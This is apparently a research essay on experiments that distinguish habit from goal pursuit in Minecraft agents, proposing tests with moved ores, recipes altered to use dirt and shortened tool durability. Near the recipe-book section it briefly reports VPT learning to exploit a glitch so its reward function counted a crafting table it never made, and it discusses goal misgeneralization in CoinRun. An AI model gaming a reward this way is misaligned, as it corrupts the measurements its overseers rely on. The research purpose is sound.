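The update is more useful for studying outdated beliefs in language-model planners. Guides written before 1.18 usually recommended mining for diamonds near height 11, where they are now scarce. A planner that stops at height 11 in a current version is probably relying on old advice. However, it could be reciting that advice or using it to get a diamond, so its choice of depth does not distinguish habit from goal pursuit.

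### What each account predicts

The agent should start with a stone pickaxe, a furnace, fuel and some spare cobblestone. Without these, it might dig just to get cobblestone for a furnace. At least three blocks of iron ore should be nearby, enough for an iron pickaxe.

In one arrangement of the experiment, the iron is on the surface in front of the agent. In the other, it is on distant hilltops, out of view, and there is none underground.

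| Account | Iron in view | Iron out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Habit of digging after making a stone pickaxe | Digs | Digs, and continues after empty shafts |
| Reflex to strike any ore it sees | Mines the iron | Depends on its other habits |
| Wants iron, believes it is underground | Mines the iron once it notices it | Digs at first, then less after empty shafts |
| Wants iron, knows it has moved | Mines the iron | Searches the surface |

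When the iron is in view, the measure is how often the agent digs down instead of going to the ore. An agent pursuing iron has no reason to ignore ore it can see, even if its belief about where iron usually lies is outdated. Digging down is therefore evidence against the goal account, provided the agent has noticed the ore. The competence check is whether the agent mines the same ore at the same distance in a cave wall, where it would normally find it. Distance matters for VPT because its input images are 128 by 128 pixels. A block five steps away is roughly 10 pixels wide and 18 high, and at twice the distance it is half as wide and half as high.

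Mining the visible iron is much weaker evidence, because a reflex to strike ore would produce the same first act as a goal. VPT has probably had plenty of chances to learn such a reflex, since Baker and colleagues report that it explores caves, where ore is often exposed. An extra trial could rule out the simplest kind of reflex by starting the agent with only a wooden pickaxe and the materials for a stone one. A wooden pickaxe can't get iron from the ore, so an agent that is pursuing iron and has learned this should make the stone pickaxe first. But training could also have produced a reflex that depends on holding the right pickaxe, which this trial would not detect.

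When the iron is out of view, both a habit and an outdated belief lead to digging, and the diagnostic measure is whether digging declines after empty shafts. How soon it should decline depends on how often a shaft finds iron in the ordinary game. Suppose that 70% of shafts do, and that the agent initially gives a 5% chance to the possibility that all the iron has gone from underground. If shafts succeed or fail independently, each empty one multiplies the odds of that possibility by 1/0.3:

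odds after n empty shafts = (0.05 / 0.95) × (1 / 0.3)ⁿ

The probability rises to 15% after one empty shaft, 37% after two, 66% after three and 87% after four. Digging a second shaft is therefore sensible, but digging a tenth is hard to justify. Diamonds would make the test much slower. If only one shaft in ten normally finds a diamond, the same agent should dig 28 empty shafts before concluding that the diamonds have probably gone. The experimenter can measure the real success rate in unaltered worlds.

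In the told version, the experimenter could tell a planner that there is no iron underground and leave it to infer that it should search above ground.

### The moved coin

A similar experiment used CoinRun, a simpler, two-dimensional game of running and jumping in which the only reward comes from touching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and then placed it at random. The agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level also collected coins placed elsewhere.

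The agents had not learned to pursue the coin. The experiment could not establish whether they were pursuing something else, such as reaching the far right, or just had a habit of moving right. In a further test, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. This counts against a goal of reaching the wall, but it is consistent with both a habit of moving right and a goal of getting as far right as possible.

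Langosco and colleagues proposed a way to distinguish goal pursuit from habit. They compare how probable the agent's movements are if it is pursuing some reward with how probable they are if it is following an arbitrary fixed rule for what to do in each situation. They calculated this only for a small grid world and note that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

CoinRun also shows why a moved-ore test needs a baseline: an agent can collect an object without seeking it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.5%. The standard agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving to the right after passing it. In Minecraft, an agent might likewise break a block of iron ore because it was in the way. The experimenter should replace the ore with plain stone in some runs and count how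 often the agent breaks that block too.

### A version that fits VPT's memory

Counting empty shafts is a poor test of VPT, which remembers only the last 6.4 seconds. A stone pickaxe takes about 0.6 seconds to break a block of stone, so digging ten or eleven blocks fills that memory. By the time VPT starts a second shaft, it has practically no record of the first. Jucys and colleagues found that an image from outside the 6.4-second window could still affect the agent's choices, but only by about 0.1%. If VPT digs as readily after ten empty shafts as after one, it may have forgotten them. DreamerV3's memory has no fixed cut-off, so the count is a better test of that agent, though the experimenter would still need to check that it retains anything about an earlier shaft.

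For VPT, the evidence and the choice have to fit within 128 frames. One way is to show the network a recorded clip and then examine what it would do next. The clip could last 100 frames, or five seconds. The camera looks into a shallow hole, passes over a block lying on the grass, and spends the last second on bare ground with neither in view. The clip has four versions, in which the hole either has iron at the bottom or is empty, and the block on the grass is either iron ore or stone. The last 20 frames are the same in all four.

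After each clip, the experimenter reads off the probabilities that VPT gives to digging where it stands, turning back to the grass and turning back to the hole. If VPT responds only to what is in front of it, these probabilities should be the same for all four clips. If it is looking for iron, it should turn back towards whichever place had some, and having seen an empty hole should make it less likely to dig. The start of the clip begins to drop out of VPT's memory 28 frames, or 1.4 seconds, after the clip ends.

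This would also need much less processor time than playing full games, which take about 15 minutes each. Because VPT's play is partly random, Jucys and colleagues estimated that detecting a change in its behaviour would take hundreds of games or more. When they replayed the same frames, they got the same probabilities every time.

A competence check could use a tree in place of the iron. If VPT doesn't turn back to a tree it saw two seconds ago, its failure to turn back for iron is only weak evidence that it isn't pursuing iron. If VPT does turn back for iron, the cause could still be a habit triggered by ore it saw two seconds earlier, because its input includes the last 128 frames. The clips can show whether VPT uses recent evidence about where iron is, but not whether it does so in order to get the iron.

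The experimenter should also test several separately trained versions of the agent. *MultiSTEVE-1s* presents 140 versions of VPT, fine-tuned with the STEVE-1 method, that differ only in the randomness of that fine-tuning. They are about equally good at familiar tasks, but in one setting the rate at which they kill villagers ranges from under 5% to nearly 50%. Even when two training runs started with weights that differed by a single bit, the resulting agents behaved almost as differently as agents from entirely separate runs. A digging habit in the public copy of VPT might therefore be an accident of one training run.

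### Why the test fails for agents that read the game's data

Moving the ore cannot distinguish goal pursuit from habit in an agent that can look up where the ore is. When Voyager's program needs a block of ore, it searches the game's data for matching blocks within 32 blocks of the agent. The search finds ore whether it is on the grass or sealed inside rock. Voyager would go straight to the moved iron, and neither a habit nor a goal would explain its success, because a search routine written by a programmer had found the target. *Odyssey* uses the same search over the same range.

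*EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this access matters, using a custom version of the game's interface with two settings. In the perception setting, an agent and its tools know only about blocks that the agent has touched or that have been in its line of sight, up to 64 blocks away, and they forget a block after 20 seconds without seeing it. In the loaded-data setting, they know every block in the loaded area around the agent, at every depth. Even in the perception setting, the agent can see in all directions and in the dark, and it never mistakes one block for another.

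Yi and colleagues ran six language models in the same agent under both settings, five times in each of ten worlds. Each run lasted an hour of game time. They also tested one model, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, 30 times per setting on a single stage, in which it started in a cave with an iron pickaxe and had to make a diamond one.

| Measure | Perception only | Loaded data |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached a diamond, three mid-sized models | 32–40% | 76–94% |
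| Runs that reached an iron pickaxe, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 92% | 96% |
| Diamond pickaxe stage completed, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 11 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Median distance travelled in that stage | 163 blocks | 66 blocks |

The largest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached a diamond in 72% of runs with perception only, so mid-sized models with loaded data did better than a stronger model without it. The task is possible from what an agent can perceive, since 22 of 30 people completed the diamond stage with the same tools and the same limited information.

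Yi and colleagues ran further tests and traced the advantage to seeing through rock. When they kept the perception setting but removed the line-of-sight rule, DeepSeek's diamond rate rose from 32% to 86%. When they gave loaded data only to the tools and still limited the model's own observations and queries to what it had perceived, the rate was 80%. In 737 of DeepSeek's 851 calls to a tunnelling tool in these runs, the tool returned a target's position before breaking any blocks. For the moved-ore test to be valid, the data must therefore be hidden from the tools as well as the language model.

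Yi and colleagues' perception setting would suit this experiment, although they did not move ores to test for habit. It records which blocks an agent has seen, so the experimenter could check whether the iron had been in view when the agent started to dig. Voyager could not run there unchanged because its tools depend on loaded data, so someone would have to rebuild its design on the new interface.

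The experimenter would also need to control for the agent's written instructions. Yi and colleagues gave the agent a skill library that lists ore depths and recommends digging branching tunnels to find diamonds. If the ores moved and the agent kept digging as before, it might only be following these instructions. An experimenter could compare three versions of the library: one with the old depths, one that doesn't mention depth, and one with the ores' new locations. If the agent still dug as before with the corrected library, that would be the best evidence of habit.

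Some planners keep notes between games, so the experimenter can also test whether failing to find iron underground in one world makes them dig less in the next. *MC-EvoBench* (2026) lets an agent gather experience in one world, freezes what it has retained, and then tests it in a reset world with a standard inventory and no information about routes or positions from the first. In a moved-ore version, one copy of a planner would first play in worlds without underground iron and another in ordinary worlds. Both would then start in the same new world with iron on the hilltops. If the first copy digs less and searches the surface sooner, it has learned something about where iron is, and the difference cannot come from tools or tunnels left over from earlier games.

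## Swapping recipe ingredients

Unlike moving the ores, changing a recipe alters the technology tree, so some familiar steps stop being useful. Suppose a stone pickaxe now takes dirt instead of cobblestone. Players make a wooden pickaxe mainly to mine their first cobblestone, so they would no longer need one. An agent that is pursuing the stone pickaxe and knows the new recipe should skip the wooden one, while an agent acting from habit should keep making it.

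Researchers have altered recipes for agents built on language models, and Tang and colleagues altered task dependencies for DreamerV3 in Crafter. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of altered recipes on VPT, STEVE-1 or either Dreamer agent in Minecraft, though an obscure earlier test may exist. The published results also don't show whether agents drop a step once it becomes useless.

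### Voyager in a game with altered recipes

Yu and Lu (2024) built ADAM, an agent that works out the technology tree by experiment. It sees its actions only as letters, so it can't guess what an action does from its name. It tries each new action several times while holding every item it has come across, and a language model guesses which items mattered. The agent then removes the suspected items one at a time. If it can still make planks without a crafting table but not without logs, it lists logs as a requirement but not the table.

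Yu and Lu then added some dependencies to Minecraft's recipes, removed others, and compared ADAM with several agents, including Voyager. All of them used a January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. Each agent had three trials of up to 200 steps, where a step is one whole action, such as gathering a log. The table gives the average number of steps in successful trials, with the number of successes in brackets.

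| Agent and recipes | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager, ordinary | 8 (3) | 10 (3) | 27 (3) | 113 (2) |
| Voyager, altered | 95 (2) | 152 (2) | none | none |
| ADAM, ordinary | 23 (3) | 33 (3) | 53 (3) | 68 (3) |
| ADAM, altered | 28 (3) | 52 (3) | 94 (3) | 109 (2) |

Voyager's collapse looks like habit, but the game's error messages could also have caused it. When Voyager fails to craft an item, a message lists what is missing, such as seven more iron ingots for a chestplate. Yu and Lu kept these messages in the altered game, where the messages may still have described the old recipes. If so, an agent that wanted a wooden pickaxe and trusted the message would collect the wrong ingredients.

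Voyager may also have slowed down mainly because it lost the advantage of knowing the recipes, rather than because the old recipes misled it. Three other language-model agents, which Yu and Lu had connected to ADAM's interface, needed 49 to 60 steps for a wooden tool in the ordinary game and 76 to 91 in the altered one, where Voyager needed 95. Voyager had been much faster in the ordinary game because its language model already knew the recipes, and the alteration made that knowledge useless. With only three trials per agent, and no count of how often Voyager retried an old recipe, the experiment can't show whether the old knowledge also held it back.

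Another of Yu and Lu's tests separates knowing recipes from inferring them. They trained Llama-2-70B, an older open-weight model, on 754 questions about Minecraft's recipes. In the ordinary game, this raised the number of times it helped ADAM find the right requirements from 23 to 27 out of 35. In the altered game, the number fell from 16 to 15. GPT-4 Turbo scored 35 out of 35 in both. Extra knowledge of the old recipes did Llama-2-70B little harm, and GPT-4 Turbo, which could reason well from the evidence, was not hindered by what it already knew.

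### XENON and the limits of self-correction

*Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) altered the rules more systematically, but in a text version of the game where the controller never fails. Its agent, XENON, keeps a list of what each item requires and whether it is produced by mining, crafting or smelting. A small language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, writes the first version of the list, and a fixed procedure then corrects it. If every action for an item keeps failing, XENON replaces the recorded ingredients with those of similarly named items it has already made, and increases the quantities after each failure. If that fails too often, it tries eight of every ingredient it has ever used.

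At the highest difficulty level, the researchers changed the rules for seven items. They replaced one ingredient with another chosen at random, changed the action so that the agent might have to mine or smelt something it used to craft, or did both. They measured the share of 67 items for which the agent had the right requirements after 3,000 steps. They also replaced parts of the fixed procedure with self-correction, in which the language model reads about its failures and proposes a fix.

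| Correction of ingredients | Correction of actions | Ordinary rules | Ingredients altered | Actions altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed procedure | Fixed procedure | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Self-correction | Fixed procedure | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| None | Fixed procedure | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Fixed procedure | Self-correction | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

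Lee and colleagues conclude that language models cannot reliably correct themselves when the rules conflict with what they know. But this model knew little even before the change, when it named the right ingredients for only 23% of items. It also failed to relearn fewer recipes than the scores suggest. The drop from 0.57 to 0.30 amounts to about 18 items, although only seven had changed, because an agent that can't make the new stone pickaxe can't try the many items that depend on it.

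In a further experiment, the researchers changed the rules halfway through and told the agents which items were affected, but not how. When only ingredients had changed, an agent that relied on self-correction relearned 80% of the affected items. This suggests that it had struggled partly because it didn't know which items had changed. Some of the recovery must have come from something other than self-correction, though, since an agent with no way to correct its predictions relearned 49%. When the actions had changed, neither agent relearned any of the affected items.

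These experiments measure how well a system corrects its knowledge, and they would give much the same results whether or not the language model had a goal. XENON's program picks the next item to attempt by a formula and keeps trying because it is coded to. ADAM's program tests each new action in the same way. Such a routine could find every new recipe even if the system did not have the goal of getting a pickaxe, and an agent with that goal could still fail because it never considered dirt as an ingredient. Yu and Lu removed some dependencies, which may have made some familiar steps useless, but they reported how many steps the agents took, not which ones.

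A false belief can stop an agent even when nobody has changed the rules. In an example from *MMG2Skill* (2026), an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to craft wheat and was carrying hay bales, which can be crafted into wheat. It apparently mistook the bales for seeds, said that Minecraft has no recipe for wheat, and gave up. With instructions drawn from a guide, the same model crafted the wheat. The first attempt doesn't clearly show that the agent lacked the goal, since it stopped only after concluding that the task was impossible.

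### How much stronger models cling to what they know

Most of the models in those experiments are old or small, so the results are weak evidence about a planner built on a current model. *SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on simulated scientific laws. It used an altered version of each of 20 well-known laws and 24 laws from papers published after GPT-6 Astra's training cutoff. The alterations changed coefficients or exponents or added new effects. The instructions warned that the simulated world might differ from familiar laws. The model had to find a formula whose predictions on new inputs fell within a set tolerance.

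| What GPT-6 Astra had to go on | Well-known law | Altered well-known law | New law | Altered new law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No observations | 56.7% | 0% | 23.6% | 0% |
| Four observations chosen in advance | 100% | 20.0% | 90.3% | 41.7% |
| Experiments it chose itself | 100% | 95.0% | 100% | 98.6% |

Zhao and colleagues argue that familiar knowledge becomes a hindrance when the law has changed. Success on the well-known laws fell from 100% to 20% with four observations, which fits that view. But altering the new laws, which the model was unlikely to have memorised, also cut success by more than half, so the altered laws were probably harder in themselves. The larger drop for the well-known laws may mean the model kept relying on what it had memorised, although the researchers altered the two collections in different ways.

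When GPT-6 Astra could run its own experiments, it nearly always found a formula that predicted well, but it found the exact formula in only 1.7% of attempts at the altered well-known laws, compared with 63.3% for the originals. According to Zhao and colleagues, powerful models tend to fit the data with polynomials instead of working out the form of the law. When the researchers gave the model four observations and a formula that combined the original and altered forms of a law, it predicted correctly every time for the altered well-known laws and in 72.2% of attempts for the altered new ones. The model could accept an unfamiliar law, but it needed either a good deal of evidence or a hint about the alternative.

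A recipe is simpler than a physical law, so a planner built on such a model would probably find the new stone pickaxe eventually. Counting its failed attempts before it tries other ingredients would then be more informative. A planner that has been told the new recipe should be able to leave out the wooden pickaxe at once. The experimenter should also remove any written plan that lists the old steps. XENON, for example, starts with a human-written plan for getting a diamond, and that plan includes a wooden pickaxe and 11 cobblestone.

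### A stone pickaxe made of dirt

The untried test changes the stone pickaxe recipe to three dirt and two sticks and keeps all other rules the same. Players can dig dirt by hand. The table shows the number of actions needed to get from an empty inventory to a stone pickaxe.

| Action | Ordinary recipe | Dirt recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Gather a log | 3 | 2 |
| Craft four planks | 3 | 2 |
| Craft four sticks | 1 | 1 |
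| Craft the table | 1 | 1 |
| Place the table | 1 | 1 |
| Craft the wooden pickaxe | 1 | 0 |
| Mine a block of stone | 3 | 0 |
| Dig a block of dirt | 0 | 3 |
| Craft the stone pickaxe | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 11 |

The old route needs nine planks: four for the table, three for the wooden pickaxe and two for sticks. The new one needs six, which saves a log. It could save more playing time than the difference between 14 and 11 suggests, because a log takes 60 consecutive ticks of chopping and the agent no longer has to find stone. Baker and colleagues found that proficient players take a median of about 970 key and mouse actions to make a crafting table and 2,790 to make stone tools. So about two thirds of the time falls after the table, where the new recipe has most of its effect.

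The diagnostic measure is how often the agent makes a wooden pickaxe before it has a stone one. Mining cobblestone is a less reliable sign of habit, because the agent still needs eight cobblestone for a furnace. It can mine them with the stone pickaxe it made from dirt and sticks, so it doesn't need a wooden one. The number of stone pickaxes would be a poor measure because an agent following the old route usually digs through dirt to reach stone, so it may collect the new ingredients by accident.

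An experimenter can change the recipe with a data pack for VPT, but would have to modify the game's code for DreamerV3. Informing these agents of the change is harder. The experimenter could place the agent next to a crafting table with three dirt and two sticks, train it until it reliably makes a stone pickaxe, and freeze its weights. The agent then starts a new game with nothing. It has learned that dirt and sticks make a stone pickaxe, but nobody has trained it to skip making a wooden pickaxe first.

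For DreamerV3, this training must leave out recordings of the early game. The agent practises in imagined sequences that start from recorded situations, so if those recordings were included, it could rehearse the new route before the test.

| Account | Untold | After training on the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Makes the wooden pickaxe | Makes it |
| Wants the stone pickaxe, relies on stored long-run predictions | Makes it | Makes it at first |
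| Wants the stone pickaxe, works out the steps | Makes it | Skips it |
| Wants the wooden pickaxe as well | Makes it | Makes it |

Skipping the wooden pickaxe would therefore be much stronger evidence of goal pursuit than making it would be of habit. An agent that skips it has used what it learned about the last step to change an earlier one, which a habit triggered by planks and a table would not do. An agent that makes it might be acting from habit, but it might also be pursuing the stone pickaxe using outdated predictions, like the miner in the dead-end shaft example.

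The competence check should start the agent at a table with two sticks, no dirt and no planks, so that it can't fall back on the wooden pickaxe and the experimenter can see whether it ever goes to dig dirt. VPT might fail this check. It collected dirt regularly before reinforcement learning, but according to *GROOT* (2023), the version trained to get diamonds lost most of its abilities outside that task.

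STEVE-1 needs a shorter test because it is suited to tasks whose results fit in a 16-frame clip. The experimenter could place it beside a crafting table with sticks and planks, ask for a stone pickaxe, and record whether it makes a wooden pickaxe or looks for dirt.

A companion test can rule out an outdated belief without changing any rule. The agent starts an ordinary game with a stone pickaxe already in its inventory, which makes a wooden one useless under the rules it knows. If it still makes a wooden pickaxe, outdated knowledge of the recipes can't be the reason. *Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks* (Obelisk Team, 2025) used a similar idea in a small grid world, keeping the rules fixed but testing the agent on a combination of elements withheld from training. After three rehearsals in a world model, the agent did better than it had before rehearsing,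 but stayed well below the best possible score.

### When the wooden pickaxe was itself rewarded

Making a useless wooden pickaxe would still not prove that an agent acts from habit. VPT and DreamerV3 both received a milestone reward for that item. If training made each rewarded item a goal, the agent might pursue a wooden pickaxe for its own sake, and would then make one under any recipe.

DreamerV3 earned the point for a wooden pickaxe only once per game. An experimenter can therefore start it with no wooden pickaxe in its inventory and edit the item record it receives to show that it has already had one.

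If an agent has already earned the point for making a wooden pickaxe but no longer has the pickaxe, the ordinary recipe still requires it to make a second one to mine stone. Making one under that recipe passes a competence check. Under the recipe that uses dirt instead of stone, the agent needs neither the point nor the tool. An agent that makes a second pickaxe only under the ordinary recipe is treating it as a means to something else. If it makes one under both recipes, a desire to collect the point no longer explains the behavior well. The agent might fail the competence check, however, because in training it would rarely have seen the point recorded as earned with no pickaxe in its inventory.

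This won't work for VPT, which has no such record and forgets everything after a few seconds. The experimenter would have to train a new version without rewards for the wooden pickaxe or cobblestone. Otherwise, the agent could want cobblestone for its own sake and the pickaxe as a way to get it. Removing the rewards from an already trained agent would take less work but be less convincing, since a desire could outlast the reward that produced it. Starting the training games near stone, with planks and a table, would replace some of the guidance the rewards gave.

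Agents trained only by imitation never received milestone rewards. Hafner and colleagues tested two versions of VPT that were probably of this kind, but neither made a wooden pickaxe in any game, so they are unsuitable for this test. A relative of Dreamer 4 is more promising because it made a wooden pickaxe in 77.3% of games and a stone one in 38.4%. It learned a world model and then copied human players, with no reinforcement learning and apparently no assigned task. If this agent kept making wooden pickaxes with the dirt recipe, a reward could not be the reason. But it learned from people who nearly always needed the wooden pickaxe, so its habit of making one may be especially strong.

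Language-model planners received no reward for milestones in Minecraft, but their instructions can have a similar effect. Voyager is instructed to discover as many different things as possible, which gives it a good reason to make a wooden pickaxe. For this test, the experimenter should ask only for a stone pickaxe.

### The recipe book

Minecraft has a recipe book, a panel beside the crafting grid that shows pictures of items and their ingredients. When a player clicks on an item, the game moves the ingredients into place. VPT learned from players who used this panel, and it can use the panel too. After the change, the book would show dirt instead of cobblestone.

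The recipe book could reveal the change in a test where the agent isn't supposed to be told about it, because the new recipe would be on the screen. It could also let an agent succeed by habit. An agent that has learned to click on the stone pickaxe whenever its picture lights up would make one as soon as it had sticks and dirt, without registering the ingredients. If it happened to pick up dirt before making a wooden pickaxe, it might even skip that step and appear to have planned the shorter route.

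One remedy is to hide the recipe book and make the agent place the ingredients by hand. The agent would first have to show that it can make an ordinary stone pickaxe this way, since it may depend on the book. Another is to leave the book visible but look only at games in which the agent has no dirt when it finishes the crafting table. The recipe's picture is then unlit, and the experimenter can see whether the agent goes to get dirt or makes a wooden pickaxe. The experimenter should also change what unlocks the recipe. The stone pickaxe ordinarily appears in the book once a player picks up cobblestone, so mining stone would still have a use if that stayed the same.

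The recipe book has already distorted one measurement of VPT. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a glitch in which the agent clicked on a crafting table in the recipe book and closed the inventory before the ingredients had moved. A table then appeared in the inventory, although the agent had not crafted it and could not use it. The reward function counted the table anyway, and VPT learned to exploit the glitch. This behavior could be a habit strengthened by reward or the pursuit of the reward itself. An experimenter who looks only at the inventory could count wooden pickaxes that don't exist, so the test should use the game's record of crafting.

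### Crafting in a single action

DreamerV3 has a related problem because it makes a stone pickaxe with a single command that names the product but not the ingredients. The command is the same under both recipes, and the game takes the required ingredients from the inventory, so the agent could make the pickaxe from dirt without detecting the change. Lee and colleagues gave their agents similar commands when using STEVE-1 as a controller, so a recipe test in that set-up would have the same weakness.

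Because DreamerV3 chooses its actions partly at random, it will sometimes give the command before it has the usual ingredients. Suppose it does so on 0.1% of ticks while standing near a table. In 20 seconds, or 400 ticks, the probability of at least one attempt is:

1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ = 33%

If the agent were carrying three dirt and two sticks, a third of such visits would produce a stone pickaxe by luck. The experimenter can measure the real rate by running the agent under the ordinary recipe with dirt in its inventory and counting how often it tries to make a stone pickaxe without cobblestone. Under the new recipe, the agent has to skip the wooden pickaxe clearly more often than that rate would produce.

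It would also help to use an ingredient the agent is unlikely to pick up by accident. Sand can be dug by hand too, but an agent in a forest would have to go and find some. If the agent, after training on the last step, walked past the stone to a beach and came back with three blocks of sand, a stray command could not explain the trip. Using sand would mean that the competence check had to include finding it, and the longer walk would give a weak agent more chances to fail.

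## Changing how long tools last

Changing how long tools last tests whether an agent adds a step ahead of need, whereas the dirt recipe tests whether it leaves out a step that has become useless. Suppose pickaxes break after a few blocks. An agent that is pursuing iron and knows about the change should take spares, or the materials for them, before it goes underground, where wood is scarce. An agent acting from habit should go down as usual and deal with each pickaxe as it breaks.

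As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published this test on Minecraft agents. The changes that Tang and colleagues made in *Mars* don't appear to include tool wear, and Lee and colleagues altered only ingredients and actions. A closer experiment may exist in research on how agents handle sudden changes in other crafting games, such as NovelGridworlds and Polycraft.

### How tools wear out

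The Minecraft Wiki gives the number of uses for each material:

| Pickaxe | Uses |
|---|---|
| Wooden | 59 |
| Stone | 131 |
| Iron | 250 |
| Diamond | 1,561 |

DreamerV3 plays an older version in which each tool has one more use. Breaking a block of stone or ore takes one use, partly breaking a block takes none, and hitting a creature with a pickaxe takes two. A wear bar appears under a tool's picture once the player has used it, then shortens and turns from green through yellow and orange to red. According to Mojang's bug report *Durability bar can appear empty*, the bar can look empty while the tool still has uses left.

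The experiment needs one edit that makes every pickaxe break after ten blocks and another that stops pickaxes from ever breaking. Microsoft's *Item Documentation* for the Bedrock edition describes settings for both. The first edit would set maximum durability to ten, and the second would set the chance that each use causes wear to zero.

The agents play the Java edition, where a command can give a player an unbreakable pickaxe, but any pickaxe the agent crafted would still wear out. The experimenter would have to modify the game's code to change how long crafted tools last in the versions VPT and DreamerV3 play. Both agents already run in modified copies of the game, so this should be a small addition.

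### Faster mining in training

Researchers have changed how fast agents break blocks, usually to make training easier. Hafner and colleagues made blocks break 100 times faster for DreamerV3, because randomness in an agent's actions makes it hard to hold down a key for long. An agent that attacks with 95% probability on each tick would complete the 60 uninterrupted ticks needed to break a log only about 5% of the time.

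Hafner and colleagues cite *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) as a precedent, but that paper describes a different remedy. Its agent had an extra action that repeated the attack for a fixed number of steps, with fewer steps for better tools. MineDojo, a platform for Minecraft research, lets researchers change the mining speed. At ten times the normal speed, a bare-handed agent gets a log with one hit instead of four or five.

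None of these edits tests for habit. They change how fast a tool works, not how many blocks it lasts, and the agents had no old rule to unlearn because they trained with the edits from the start. Faster mining probably still wears tools out, since the only blocks that cause no wear are those a bare hand can break instantly.

*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) reports that its agent, Mirror, made an iron pickaxe in 8.6% of games, compared with 1.7% for DreamerV3, even though DreamerV3 had faster block breaking. The two agents differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mining speed. A trained DreamerV3 returned to normal speed might well fail because it had never learned to hold down the attack key, and that failure wouldn't be evidence about its goals.

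Some researchers also change rules when they test an agent. *JARVIS-1* (2023), which presents a language-model planner, lists several such changes, including one that lets the agent keep its items when it dies. The list doesn't mention tool wear.

### Why replacing a broken pickaxe proves little

An agent that makes a new pickaxe when the old one breaks may be doing so to keep mining, or it may have a habit of crafting whenever its hand is empty. Every ordinary game starts with an empty hand and rewards the agent for making a pickaxe soon afterwards, so training has had many chances to strengthen that habit. VPT probably also encountered broken tools in training, because its games lasted ten minutes and a stone pickaxe breaks after about 80 seconds of steady digging in stone.

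The never-breaking pickaxe has a similar problem. An agent that crafts a pickaxe whenever its hand is empty will make fewer of them, because its hand never becomes empty. It would seem to have understood that it no longer needs to replace them, although it had no expectation about how long they last.

The test for goal pursuit is therefore whether the agent has prepared by the time it starts to dig down, either with spare pickaxes or with the sticks and crafting table to make more. Its pickaxe should still be new at that point, so that neither an empty hand nor a short red durability bar can trigger crafting.

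### A 50-block descent

The agent starts on bare stone beside a tree and a crafting table. It has 12 cobblestone and a new stone pickaxe, which will break after mining ten blocks. The 49 blocks directly below the agent are stone, and the 50th is iron ore. To mine all 50 blocks and collect the iron, the agent needs 50 / 10 = 5 pickaxes, so it needs four more.

| Material | All five pickaxes | Four spares |
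|---|---|---|
| Cobblestone | 15 | 12 |
| Sticks | 10 | 8 |
| Planks for the sticks | 6, with two sticks left over | 4 |
| Logs for the planks | 2, with two planks left over | 1 |

The agent can make all four spares from its cobblestone and one log, which takes three seconds to chop. It could also carry the sticks and the table and craft the pickaxes on the way down, using the cobblestone it digs out. Or it could take two logs, which make eight planks, enough for eight sticks and a new table. The experimenter should therefore count wood in every form as well as finished pickaxes.

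An agent that prepares can reach the iron after about 30 seconds of digging. An agent that only reacts loses its pickaxe ten blocks down, where it has plenty of cobblestone but no wood. If it can climb out without filling the shaft and makes one pickaxe on each trip, its pickaxes will break at depths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 blocks before the fifth reaches the iron. In total, it will climb 100 blocks and go back down another 100.

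Baker and colleagues report that VPT learned from human videos to climb by jumping and placing a block underneath itself. An agent that climbed out this way could do even worse, because it would refill the shaft. One new pickaxe would then break at a depth of ten again, and the agent would never get any deeper.

The agent could also dig through stone with its bare hands, at about 7.5 seconds per block, but it can't collect iron ore that way. Digging the stone by hand and saving its pickaxe for the ore would be another sign of preparation. But this would take about six minutes, so chopping a log is a much better plan.

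### When carrying spares is itself a habit

An agent might carry spares because the people it learned from did, or because it earned rewards for the materials. Baker and colleagues rewarded VPT for up to eight logs, although it needed only five, and for up to 20 planks and 16 sticks. Sixteen sticks are enough for eight pickaxes, so VPT could look well prepared when it was only collecting what training had rewarded. Even under the normal rules, it also has reason to carry a crafting table, because it will need one to make its iron pickaxe.

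Spare stone pickaxes are a better measure for VPT because it earned a reward for only one per game. Spare wooden ones are less informative because VPT sometimes burns wooden pickaxes as fuel. For the agent that Kanitscheider and colleagues trained, spare stone pickaxes could also be misleading, because that agent received a bonus for collecting several copies of an item, with each copy worth half as much as the one before.

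DreamerV3 may have the opposite problem and never make a second pickaxe while it still has the first. It earned one reward per item, and Hafner and colleagues found that it made fewer additional items later in training. A competence check should establish that the agent can make a spare pickaxe under the ordinary rules. For a planner, the experimenter can ask for two stone pickaxes.

The number of spares should also be compared across tool lives and depths. The number needed is:

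spares = (depth / tool life, rounded up) − 1

| Tool life | 20-block descent | 50-block descent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 blocks | 1 | 4 |
| 25 blocks | 0 | 1 |
| 50 blocks | 0 | 0 |

Varying both depth and tool life matters most for language-model planners, whose training data probably includes advice to carry spare tools. A planner told that pickaxes now break quickly might follow that advice and make one or two spares whatever the depth. If the number of spares rises with depth and falls as tools last longer, a simple habit is a poor explanation. A cautious agent might take one more than it needs, so the pattern matters more than the exact number.

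### What each account predicts

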